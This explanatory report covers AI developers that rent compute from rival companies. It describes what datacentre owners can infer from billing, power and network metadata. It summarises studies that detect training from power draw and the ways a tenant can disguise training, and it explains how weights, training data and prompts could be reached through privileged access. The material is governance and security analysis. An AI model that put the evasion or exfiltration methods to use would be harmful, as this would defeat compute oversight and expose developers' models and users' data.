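# When one company owns the datacentres its AI rivals depend on: what it can see, what could follow, and how to limit it

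## Why AI developers rent datacentres from their competitors

An AI model such as Claude, ChatGPT or Grok is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Developers produce the weights through training, in which thousands of specialised chips process text, images and other data for weeks or months, adjusting the numbers until the model performs well. Running the finished model to answer a request is called inference. Training and inference both use compute, the processing capacity of AI chips in datacentres. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it.

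Several leading AI developers rent almost all of the compute they use, often from companies that build competing models. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, rents from Google, which makes Gemini, from Amazon and Microsoft, which also develop models, and since May 2026 from SpaceX, which owns the Grok developer xAI. Each of these companies is a rival owner, meaning that it owns or operates datacentres that a competitor depends on. A neutral host rents out compute but develops no competing frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability).

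AI developers rent datacentres in large part because their need for computing power grows faster than they can build. OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have disclosed its compute over time in terms of electrical power. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the disclosed figures at about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, roughly a tripling every year. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors ahead of its stock market flotation, cites an industry benchmark of about two years to bring a new 100-megawatt datacentre online. In that time, the power needs of a developer growing as OpenAI did would increase about ninefold. SpaceX claims to have started the first cluster of its Colossus datacentre in only 122 days, inside the shell of an existing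 factory, and the first cluster of Colossus II in 91.

Renting also replaces the huge cost of building datacentres with monthly payments, though these are still large. Compute was Anthropic's largest operating expense in the second quarter of 2026, at $5.6 billion against revenue of $11.6 billion, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). A compute shortage quickly affects customers. After the first SpaceX deal, Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits on Claude Code, its programming tool, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* (2026).

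### What the tenant rents and what the owner keeps

A datacentre has several layers, and rental contracts can divide them between owner and renter in different ways. The lowest layer is the site, which consists of the building, power supply, cooling, locks and guards. The next is the hardware, which consists of chips mounted in servers, storage, and the network that joins them into a cluster. Above that, host software starts the servers, installs updates and assigns work to them. In a cloud, it can also split one physical server into several virtual machines for different customers. Some datacentres also have a top layer, a managed model service, which is a cloud product through which the owner runs a developer's model for end customers or resells it to them.

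The usual division of control looks like this, though individual contracts differ:

| Layer | Tenant rents a whole site | Tenant rents cloud machines | Developer sells through the owner's service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and power | Owner | Owner | Owner |
| Chips and network | Owner supplies and repairs them; tenant has exclusive use | Owner; tenant uses the machines assigned to it | Owner |
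| Host software | Tenant or owner, depending on the contract | Owner | Owner |
| Running the model | Tenant | Tenant, inside its rented machines | Usually the owner, on terms agreed with the developer |
| Dealing with end customers | Tenant | Tenant | Owner, wholly or in part |

A tenant with a whole site can often run its own software from the operating system upwards, and no other customers use neighbouring machines. The owner's staff still control physical access and power, and they usually replace broken parts. With a cloud tenant, the owner also controls the host software. A developer that sells through the owner's service gives up control of most of the stack in return for access to the owner's existing customers. One developer may use all three arrangements at once, with the same owner or with several, so what an owner controls depends on the contract.

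Anthropic has begun to lease chips itself and place them in dedicated facilities that others operate on its behalf, a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. This separates the supplier of the chips from the supplier of the building, but Anthropic still relies on another company to operate the building.

### Owning chips and using them

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, often called hyperscalers, together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI found that Google had the most because of the TPU chips it designs. An article that longform.social reposted gives Epoch's figures for the other four in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed: just under 3.5 million for Microsoft, roughly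 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over 1 million for Oracle.

These are estimates from company accounts, analysts and press reports. They leave out some owners, and peak speed is an imperfect guide to how much useful work a chip does. They also stop before most of SpaceX's 2026 expansion.

Ownership figures do not show who runs models on the chips. When a developer rents from a cloud company, Epoch AI counts the chips as the cloud company's. For use, Epoch AI made a separate set of estimates, covering research, training and inference in December 2025:

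| Developer | Compute used, in H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges overlap too much to tell who was first. The contrast between Anthropic and xAI, in the third and last rows, is more certain. Anthropic used nearly twice as much compute as xAI but owned almost none of it. Before SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only major stand-alone developer that owned most of the compute it used.

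A developer that distrusts the company it rents from has other options. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers together probably used under half. Some large owners are also not close rivals. Oracle uses its chips mainly to rent out compute, and CoreWeave, the largest of the newer clouds that specialise in AI, had 850 megawatts of active capacity by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI rents from both. The four largest owners all have laboratories working on large models, but Epoch AI judges Google's and Meta's to be much more advanced than Microsoft's and Amazon's, and Meta had no cloud division when Epoch AI wrote.

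World totals, however, make the tenant's position look stronger than it is, because training a frontier model takes a very large number of chips connected by a fast network, and few sites offer that. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, claimed in late November 2026 that rents for large, complete training clusters were rising while rents for clusters of fewer than about 5,000 chips were falling, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁* (2026). SpaceX rents out large clusters, so he has an interest in making this claim. The research firm SemiAnalysis did report falling prices for small clusters. According to its figures, cited in Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, SpaceX cut the hourly rent of an Nvidia Blackwell chip from $15–15.50 to $10–12 for smaller customers.

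### Supplier, investor, reseller and competitor

Infobae reported that Anthropic's prospectus describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as investors, competitors and customers, and warns investors about the company's reliance on suppliers that compete with it. All three sell Anthropic computing capacity. Epoch AI notes that they also run services that give their cloud customers access to outside developers' models, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic. So a cloud provider that sells a business access to Claude may also sell Anthropic computing capacity, own shares in it and offer a model of its own in the same catalogue.

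These large contracts bind both sides for years. CoinGape's *Anthropic Agrees to Pay SpaceX Up to $84.5 Billion for Compute* reports that Anthropic's confidential September draft listed commitments of at least $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and about $31.4 billion to Microsoft. The draft has since been updated, and IBTimes UK puts Anthropic's total commitments in the 10 November filing at about $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. According to Infobae, the contracts with the three cloud companies mostly cannot be cancelled unless one side commits a serious breach and fails to correct it, and Anthropic must pay even for capacity it doesn't use.

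Investors do not necessarily get a vote. According to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's Class N shares carry no voting rights beyond those the law requires and are held primarily by "strategic business partners", whom the cover does not name. A cloud company with such shares gains from Anthropic's success as well as from its rent, so it has commercial reasons to treat its tenant well that a pure competitor would lack.

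Google is the largest owner of AI compute in the world, but since June 2026 it has also rented from SpaceX. Hyperscalers rent from one another and from smaller clouds when their own construction falls behind. Meta has signed contracts with Google and CoreWeave, and Microsoft rents capacity from specialist clouds and rents it on to its own customers, so a developer may be using datacentres that its provider doesn't own.

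### The SpaceX contracts

SpaceX entered this market by acquiring xAI in a merger that took effect on 2 February 2026. The merger brought Grok and the Colossus datacentres into a company that Musk leads as chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. SpaceX reported that the AI business made an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 and required $12.7 billion of capital spending. Ten days after the merger, Musk called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil" on X, his social network, but three months later SpaceX was renting a datacentre to Anthropic.

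Accounts differ on why the capacity was available. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into network delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other datacentres. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Turns to Reflection AI in $6.3B Compute Deal* reports that Musk denied that weak demand for Grok had left him with spare chips.

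Anthropic announced on 6 May 2026 that it would take all of Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, which has more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. On 20 May, the first public version of SpaceX's prospectus disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June. Either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Willison (2026) preserves the original termination wording, which set no minimum period.

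The exit terms then changed twice. On 28 May Musk called the arrangement a 180-day lease, with 90 days' notice thereafter, and said that SpaceX had asked for the short term. He wrote that SpaceX would give Anthropic a reasonable way out, but that "we might need it back at some point" if compute became scarce (NDTV, *Elon Musk Says SpaceX-Anthropic Deal Has An Expiry Date*, 2026). The amended prospectus of 1 June let either party give notice after an initial three months. Read literally, Musk promised Anthropic a longer minimum than the prospectus did, but he may have meant the three months plus the 90 days' notice, which total about 180 days.

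Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October contained the second change, along with a far larger deal. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings. By October Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029, against roughly $44–46 billion under the June terms. It had also agreed to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. Neither side can give notice on the first agreement before January 2027 or on the second before March 2027. The 90-day clause then applies again, so the first agreement could end around April 2027 at the earliest, and the second between late May and the end of June.

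The $120.5 billion is therefore a maximum, reached only if both companies choose to continue. Anthropic's cloud contracts commit it to paying Amazon, Google and Microsoft for years, while the SpaceX agreements expose it to the risk of losing a large part of its computing, which SpaceX can take away within three months from early 2027. This is separate from any reported right to reclaim compute from a tenant whose AI does harm. SpaceX told investors in June that the structure lets it earn money from its capacity while still being able to reallocate it to its own projects.

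Google followed with its own deal in June and pays about $920 million a month until June 2029. Reflection AI, a start-up founded by two former DeepMind researchers to build models with openly published weights, agreed to pay $150 million a month from July 2026 to May 2029. At full rates, the three tenants would pay SpaceX about $4.2 billion a month, with close to three-quarters coming from Anthropic.

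SpaceX has quickly come to rely on that income. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that cloud agreements signed in the second quarter had already brought in $1.6 billion, and that the company's compute capacity had grown from 0.4 to 1.4 gigawatts in a year. A customer SpaceX calls only "Customer B" supplied 19.5% of its revenue in that quarter and 34.5% in the third, when total revenue was $14.6 billion. Bloomberg, citing a person familiar with the matter, identified Customer B as Anthropic, but SpaceX's filings do not. The figures are consistent with that identification, since the third-quarter share comes to about $5 billion, or two-thirds of the $7.56 billion that Business Today gives as the revenue of SpaceX's AI division. Another unnamed buyer, "Customer A", accounted for 16.6% of SpaceX's revenue.

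In June SpaceX argued to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, that its business did not substantially depend on the Anthropic agreements because it could easily redeploy the chips to other customers or to its own models. It therefore did not file the contracts. That argument is harder to sustain when one customer provides a third of revenue, although this dependence gives SpaceX a strong financial reason to keep that customer's confidence.

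It is unclear whether Anthropic will keep renting from SpaceX. On 11 November an account on X shared a summary of a meeting where Anthropic had supposedly told analysts that the SpaceX contract would not run beyond mid-2027. IT之家 repeats the remark as fact, but Infobae reported that neither company had confirmed it and that no notice of cancellation had been found. Later that month SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic would not renew a lease on about 50,000 of Nvidia's older H200 chips. Musk maintained that Anthropic would probably keep renting and wanted much more. Both could be true, since Anthropic could give up old chips while renting new ones.

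### Sharing Colossus II

Anthropic's deal with SpaceX covered only Colossus 1 when it was announced on 6 May, but it later expanded to Colossus II. Anthropic's Tom Brown wrote publicly on 20 May that the company would be scaling up on newer GB200 chips at Colossus II throughout June. Some reports still mention only Colossus 1, but SpaceX told investors in June that Anthropic's capacity, by then about 325,000 Nvidia chips, spanned both sites. The same page of SpaceX's prospectus places the training of Grok 5 at Colossus II, and Reflection AI's contract draws entirely on that site. At least two outside developers have therefore rented space in the complex where SpaceX was training its own next model.

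SpaceX supplies the processors, storage and network as well as the building under contracts it calls "Cloud Services Agreements". According to its prospectus summary, Anthropic keeps ownership of its content, models and related data, but owning the weights does not determine who can reach the machines that hold them. The summary does not mention separate halls, networks or administrators, or whether staff who maintain a tenant's servers may also work on Grok. The press reports on the contracts cover prices and exit dates, and do not show how SpaceX keeps its tenants apart either.

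SpaceX openly sought data from another customer, Cursor, which makes a popular AI programming tool. In April 2026 SpaceX agreed to provide Cursor with compute and took an option to buy the company for $60 billion, which it moved to exercise within months. SpaceX told investors it expected that access to the prompts, corrections and software design decisions generated by Cursor's users would improve Grok's training. Cursor had agreed to collaborate on models, so this isn't evidence of misuse, but it shows that SpaceX considers the data passing through an AI company's product valuable for training its own model.

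## What an owner learns from bills, power use and network traffic

SpaceX hoped to learn from the content of Cursor users' work, but a datacentre owner also learns a good deal about its tenants without reading any content. Sending invoices, keeping power and cooling steady, replacing broken parts and routing traffic all produce figures on how much a tenant computes and when. These figures are called operational metadata, meaning facts about a workload other than its content.

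*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what compute providers record, using the privacy policies of large and small providers and six interviews. Providers already hold customer details, billing data, and measurements of power draw and of traffic between servers. Some also record how busy each chip is. Providers don't normally see a customer's code, training data or training settings, because their systems are designed to keep this material from them.

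That study concerns ordinary clouds. A tenant that rents a whole site and runs its own software may be able to keep the chip readings to itself. The owner still has the contract, the power meters and the repair requests, and it may also run the network.

### What an owner can infer from each record

A tenant has to reveal some of its plans to reserve capacity. If a developer asks for 100,000 chips in one cluster from March, the owner knows roughly when a large training run could start and how big it could be. Heim and colleagues point out that a customer who requests tens of thousands of AI chips joined by a fast network is much more likely than other customers to be planning large-scale training. The owner also learns early when a tenant's needs change, because the tenant has to say whether it will renew.

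Invoices record chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours the tenant had them. Cloud providers charge by the hour or second for machines rented on demand, so those bills closely track a tenant's activity. But a fixed monthly fee, such as the one Anthropic pays SpaceX, shows only that the capacity was available. The owner can check the power meter to see whether the tenant used it, because chips draw far more electricity when working than when idle.

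Network equipment also shows which servers are working on the same job, based on the traffic inside the cluster. Traffic in and out of the cluster, which providers meter and sometimes charge for, shows how much data the tenant exchanges with the outside world. A model that serves customers receives requests and sends answers all day, while a large training run communicates little with the internet.

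An owner that supplies the storage can roughly estimate a model's size. Developers periodically save copies of the weights during training in case of a crash, and each copy shows up as a sudden large write, even when the tenant has encrypted it. A model with a trillion weights, stored in two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. The estimate is rough because saved copies often also contain working values that the training software needs in order to resume, which can make them several times larger.

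Repair requests may show which machines are training. In most large training runs, every chip has to wait for the slowest one before starting the next step, so a single faulty server holds up thousands of others. A tenant in the middle of a run will want the server fixed or replaced at once, whereas a tenant serving customers can usually send their requests to other machines. The studies of workload classification described below did not test storage or repair records, so the inferences from both rest on how training works, and nobody has measured their accuracy.

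An owner that resells a developer's model through a managed model service receives much more detailed records. It knows who the customers are, what each one pays, which model they use, how their use grows and when they switch to another developer's model in the same catalogue. Heim and colleagues list marketing new services among the ordinary purposes for which providers collect customer records. An owner that competes with the developer would know from these records which customers to approach.

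The Information's article *Are AI Providers Really a Threat to Their Customers?* examined a similar worry, that AI developers might use their business customers' corporate data to build competing products. It concluded that the real threat was subtler and had more to do with high-level usage data. The same reasoning applies to cloud companies that stand between developers and their customers, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft do. The SpaceX contracts described so far cover only computing capacity, so SpaceX would see the total load from Claude's users but not a list of who they are.

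### How training looks different from inference

Training a large model consists of a long series of nearly identical steps. In each step, thousands of chips process a batch of data and calculate how the weights should change. They then exchange their results, so that every chip continues from the same updated weights. The chips draw a lot of power while they calculate and less while they wait for the exchange to finish.

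According to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), the training cycle repeats about once a second, and power falls by about 30% while the chips exchange results. Because all the chips' power use rises and falls together, the rhythm is visible at the meter for the whole building. Inference has no steady rhythm, because requests arrive at irregular times and the software adds requests to the batch and removes them at every step.

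Training also takes about three times as much computation as inference for the same amount of text. Both run the model forwards, but training then requires working out the changes to the weights, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward run (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*).

An owner may notice these differences without looking for them. Large training runs cause power swings big enough that datacentre and grid operators treat them as an engineering problem, so the staff who keep the supply stable have to know when the swings occur.

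### How accurately software can tell them apart

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) still listed reliable classification of workloads as training, inference or non-AI computing as an open question. In the best-known earlier result, classifiers distinguished AI workloads across ten model architectures with 95% accuracy, using a public collection of more than 3,000 jobs at MIT. Heim and colleagues doubted that this would carry over to commercial datacentres, because researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few hardware set-ups. They also thought a 5% error rate might be too high for a provider that reports customers to a regulator. An owner that is only curious about a rival can tolerate more errors, because a wrong guess does it little harm and it can watch the same tenant for months.

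Three studies from 2026 give better evidence. Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips report once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. They collected 1,404 runs on nine chip models and trained a classifier to separate training from everything else. It was right 98.2% of the time, and it mistook about 3% of the non-training samples for training. The largest machines they tested had eight chips.

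Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used only electric current to identify what a chip was doing. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power draw when the chip updated the model's weights, which happens because memory speed limits that operation.

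Kimpson and colleagues instead studied the building's meter, to which an owner has the surest access. The rhythm of a real training run speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or network links clog, so a search for one fixed frequency loses it. They used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a drifting signal. It caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

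This last result comes entirely from simulated data, because measurements of whole AI datacentres are proprietary. The researchers based their simulation of training on published measurements, but they built the simulation of inference themselves and have not checked it against real traces. They also warn that other periodic loads, such as a large batch of inference jobs or the chips' own power management, can look like training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that power monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. That limitation matters less to an owner that already knows its tenant is an AI developer.

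Another limitation of the two hardware studies is that their ordinary training runs were mostly conventional training and fine-tuning. Frontier developers now also use a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and software adjusts the model's weights according to how good they were. This mixes inference with training, so it would probably be harder to classify.

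### What a tenant can do to disguise training

A tenant can disguise training by changing how it schedules the work, but this usually makes training slower. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four methods on their single chip: splitting up the weight updates, slowing the chip down, mixing training with decoy inference, and training only a small add-on to the model between long stretches of inference. These methods slowed training by 28% to 69%. A classifier trained on three of the methods detected the fourth at least 99% of the time, except when the fourth was the small add-on, which it detected 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule based on the dip in power raised that detection rate to 98% or more.

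Rahman and Tajdari put their classifier through five rounds of attack and defence with 20 families of disguise. The possible evaders included a cloud tenant. In the hardest test, the evader could study the classifier. For example, it could run a copy alongside the training job and switch to other work whenever the estimated probability of training reached 30%. After being retrained on other attacks of this kind, the classifier caught between 43% and 87% of those it had not seen before. It detected at least 99.6% of cases in which several chips worked together, as they always do in frontier training, because the traffic between chips provides more clues.

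In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, most attempts to disguise training failed at the level of the whole building. The detection method found every training run that was mixed with other work, even when training made up only a fifth of the load. Random pauses hid at most 24% of the five-minute windows and more than doubled the training time.

The best disguise was to vary the amount of work in each step, which hid up to 73% of the windows without slowing the chips. The method still caught 87% of these runs within a day, with false alarms in about 0.1% of cases. The disguise also made training less efficient. In one experiment, a very small language model needed 93% more compute to reach the same result, or 81% more once the researchers had tuned the settings. Nobody has measured how much extra compute the disguise would require at frontier scale.

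A tenant is in a weaker position than the evader in those simulations, who ran the datacentre and was hiding from an outside inspector. An operator could install batteries that smooth the power draw before it reaches the inspector's meter, but a tenant generally can't, because the owner chooses the power equipment and decides where the meters go. A developer probably wouldn't nearly double the cost of a training run to hide its dates from a landlord, because training in a different company's datacentre would be cheaper.

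### Estimating the size of a training run

Once an owner knows that a cluster is training, it can estimate how much computation the run uses. It multiplies the number of chips by the peak speed of each chip, the length of the run and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Suppose that 100,000 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second, run for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, at 40% utilisation:

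100,000 × 10^15 × 7,776,000 × 0.40 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

The owner supplied the chips, so it knows their number and their peak speed, and the power meter or the network gives it the dates. Utilisation depends on the tenant's software and is harder to know. The result changes in proportion:

| Assumed utilisation | Total operations over 90 days |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 30% | 2.3 × 10^26 |
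| 40% | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| 50% | 3.9 × 10^26 |
| 60% | 4.7 × 10^26 |

Published estimates of this kind can be rough. Heim and colleagues say that a run of 10^26 operations needs about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days at 34% utilisation. Those chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in that time if each had a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second.

Other assumptions can be wrong. If 30% of the chips were serving customers or running small experiments, the main run was 30% smaller than the calculation suggests. Peak speed also depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. On Nvidia's older A100 chip, the peak doubles from 312 trillion to 624 trillion operations a second when it switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. An owner that can read the chips' activity counters can narrow the range of estimates considerably.

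The electricity bill is a poor substitute for those counters. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy an A100 uses per operation and found that it varied about 13-fold with the number format alone. For 16-bit numbers alone, it still varied by a factor of two, depending largely on the values being multiplied. An owner can therefore tell reliably from power use that the chips are busy, but can estimate only roughly how much they compute.

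An owner that sees the whole training run should be able to estimate its size to within a factor of two or three, which is close enough to tell a new flagship model from a minor update. OpenAI's power capacity has roughly tripled each year, so an error of that size equals about a year of growth at the frontier.

### What the figures reveal about the next model

Timing is probably the most useful thing an owner learns. It can see when a long training run starts, whether it stops and restarts, and when it ends. Smaller jobs follow as the developer refines the model, and these may have a different rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues' simulations assume that fine-tuning usually cycles more slowly than the main training run. Before a release, the developer has to set aside chips to serve the new model and may ask for more. From these signs together, the owner could predict a launch weeks or months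 ahead. It could also be wrong, because a finished model may disappoint its developer or fail safety tests.

It is much harder to tell how good the model will be. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's performance and its compute and data, once made rough forecasts possible. An owner knows the compute but not the data. Since late 2024, developers have also gained more from letting models compute for longer before they answer. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a case in which extra computation while answering let a Qwen model with only 4 billion weights match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.

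In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in one design may take only 10^24 in another that uses more computation per answer. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but a hundredfold gap would be much larger than any error in the worked example. An owner that also hosts the tenant's inference can see that load grow, but it can't easily tell whether the model has more users or is using more computation on each question.

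The training data and most of the method stay hidden as well. Traffic between chips is a partial exception, since its pattern depends on how the developer has divided the model among them. An expert could infer something about the model's design from this pattern, but far less than they would need to reproduce it.

### How much of this a rival would not already know

Outsiders already know a lot about the scale of AI developers' operations. SpaceX's own filings disclosed how many of its chips Anthropic was using and what Anthropic paid each month. Satellite images show when a new datacentre has its roof, cooling equipment and power connection. A released model's price and speed give clues to its size. Epoch AI's 90% range for Anthropic's total compute use in December 2025 spans only a factor of two. A datacentre owner knows exactly how much of that compute it supplies, but this is only a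 modest improvement on what the public can work out.

Outsiders know much less about how a developer divides its chips between training and inference, when a training run began, or whether it failed. They usually find out when the company announces a model or somebody leaks the information. The datacentre's owner can know months earlier and with more confidence, which could help it time its own releases or decide how much capacity to build. This advantage ends once the model is out. Records from resale stay useful for longer, because a developer doesn't normally publish what each customer spends.

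Using several suppliers reduces what any one of them can see. Even at their maximum, Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX are worth less than a seventh of its total commitments. If activity at Colossus fell, SpaceX could not tell from its own meters whether demand for Claude had dropped or Anthropic had moved the work to Google or Amazon. Similarly, a cloud company that resells Claude doesn't see the customers who buy from Anthropic directly or through another cloud.

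Spreading work around does less to hide a single large training run. Such a run needs many chips on one fast network, so the company that hosts it can usually observe all of it. If the tenant splits the run between sites, heavy traffic leaving the cluster suggests that machines elsewhere are taking part, but doesn't show how many. A tenant could also start training a model with one supplier and continue with another. Neither supplier would know the total computing used, but Heim and colleagues note that each could still see how fast the tenant was computing, which is enough to recognise a frontier-scale run.

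A tenant with enough capacity elsewhere can choose which part of its business a rival can see. If it trains its models with a neutral host and uses the rival's datacentre only to serve customers, the rival can track growth in demand but gets little warning of the next model. Anthropic could in principle split its work this way between SpaceX and its other suppliers, but large connected clusters are scarce, and the newest chips at Colossus II are well suited to training.

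## How an owner could reach weights, training data and prompts

Meters and invoices show an owner how much computing a tenant does. To read the tenant's weights, training data or customers' prompts, the owner would have to use its privileged access, meaning an operator's control over machines, storage, networks or premises, which ordinary customers lack. What the owner could read this way depends on where the material is, who holds the encryption keys and whose software runs the server.

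Weights are the most valuable of the three. The research organisation RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, points out that someone who has copied them needs only enough compute to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the way its layers fit together. An expert might infer the architecture from the weights. A datacentre owner that competes with the model's developer already has the compute and employs such experts.

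### From storage to the chip

A finished model is stored as a set of files, which developers normally encrypt so that a technician who removes a drive can't read them without the key. But cloud storage services often manage the keys for their customers, in which case the owner's systems can decrypt the files. A tenant can keep the keys itself, although it still has to send them to a server in the owner's building whenever it loads the model.

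The files then travel over the datacentre's network to the servers that will run the model. Encryption in transit protects them from anyone who taps the cables. But at the server, software decrypts the files and puts the weights into host memory, the main memory of the server's ordinary processor. Host memory can be read by an administrator who controls the operating system, or by anyone who controls the hypervisor, the program beneath the operating system that creates a cloud's virtual machines.

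The weights travel from host memory to the AI chip over a link, often a standard connection called PCIe. *Hermes Attack* (2020) showed that an observer could reconstruct a whole model from the traffic on this link. The researchers worked out the data format on three Nvidia platforms and rebuilt neural networks that were as accurate as the originals. They needed access to the hardware inside the server, which an owner's staff have and an outside hacker normally lacks.

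The Hermes result is now mainly of historical interest. The networks were tiny compared with today's leading language models, which run across many chips, so each link carries only part of the weights. Nvidia's main datacentre chips since the H100, released in 2022, can also encrypt traffic on the link, but only in a mode that somebody has to switch on.

The weights stay in the chip's memory while the model is running, because the chip reads them for every word it produces. *LeftoverLocals* (2024) showed that many chips left one program's data in a small working area of memory, where the next program could read it. An ordinary user who shared a chip with somebody else could use this to recover a language model's answers to that person. Earlier research had found similar leaks on Nvidia chips, even between virtual machines.

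The chips affected in 2024 came from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination, which issued or promised fixes for at least some of their products. Frontier developers also usually rent whole chips, so other customers don't run programs on the same chips. An owner that controls the host software wouldn't need a flaw like this, because it can already read what that software handles.

Encrypting weights on disk and in transit doesn't protect them during use, because a chip can't calculate with encrypted numbers at a practical speed. The server needs the key to decrypt the weights first, so whoever controls the server can get at both the key and the weights. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while it is being used, can close much of this gap.

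Training creates more opportunities to copy the weights than inference does. Traffic between the chips is often unencrypted, because encryption would slow it down, and each saved copy of the unfinished model must also be protected. RAND recommends keeping all copies on a few closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can access them.

### Training data, code and prompts

Training data follow the same route as weights but don't stay on the chip. Servers read the data from storage, decrypt them in host memory, split the text into short pieces called tokens and send these to the chips in batches. An administrator of those servers could read the data at any point after decryption.

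The full training dataset may be of limited use to a rival. Developers collect much of their data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so a competitor probably has similar material. The dataset is also large. RAND cites a rumour of more than 10 terabytes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The parts that a competitor can't easily get elsewhere are smaller, such as examples written by paid experts or records of how users corrected a model's work. SpaceX wanted such user records from Cursor.

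The training code is on the same machines, and it may be worth more than the data. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to RAND's earlier report, examines how to protect the techniques and design knowledge that make models better. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute a language model needed for a given performance halved about every eight months because of better algorithms. A useful technique may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, so a rival could take it without moving much data.

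A user's prompt travels encrypted over the internet to a front-end server, which decrypts it, checks the user's account and passes it to a server that runs the model. That server turns the text into tokens and processes them on its chip, and the answer returns by the same route. If the developer operates the front end, the prompt is readable only in the memory of machines that run the developer's software, but if the owner operates it, the owner's software receives the prompt first and decrypts it.

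Copies of a prompt can remain after the user has received the answer. Companies keep logs to detect misuse, and many also save intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to process the same text twice. A prompt is often only a few kilobytes long, but it may contain a company's source code or a patient's medical history.

### How the rental arrangement changes the owner's reach

The table shows who could read the material if nothing beyond ordinary encryption protected it:

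| Material | Tenant rents a whole site and runs its own software | Tenant rents cloud machines | Owner runs the model as a managed service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files in storage | Tenant, if it keeps the keys | Tenant, and the owner if its storage service manages the keys | Owner |
| Weights and training data in memory | Tenant; owner through firmware or physical access | Tenant, and whoever controls the host software | Owner |
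| Prompts and answers | Tenant; owner through firmware or physical access | Tenant, and whoever controls the host software | Owner, and sometimes the developer |

In the first column, an owner would have to tamper with equipment to read anything. In the second, it could read content through software it already operates, although large cloud companies design their systems to keep their own staff out. In the third, handling the content is part of the service. Goemans and colleagues make a similar distinction when discussing how cloud companies might look for dangerous uses of AI. On a managed service, an automated system could keep and inspect selected logs. They think monitoring content might require advances in confidential computing when customers rent hardware to run their own models.

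### What Amazon, Google and Microsoft may keep and read

Amazon offers other developers' models through a managed service called Bedrock. According to the *Data protection* page of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, the developer delivers its model and Amazon copies the software for running and training it into accounts that the Bedrock team owns. The developer can't enter these accounts, so it can't read customers' prompts there. This restriction doesn't protect the developer from Amazon, which owns the accounts holding the developer's software.

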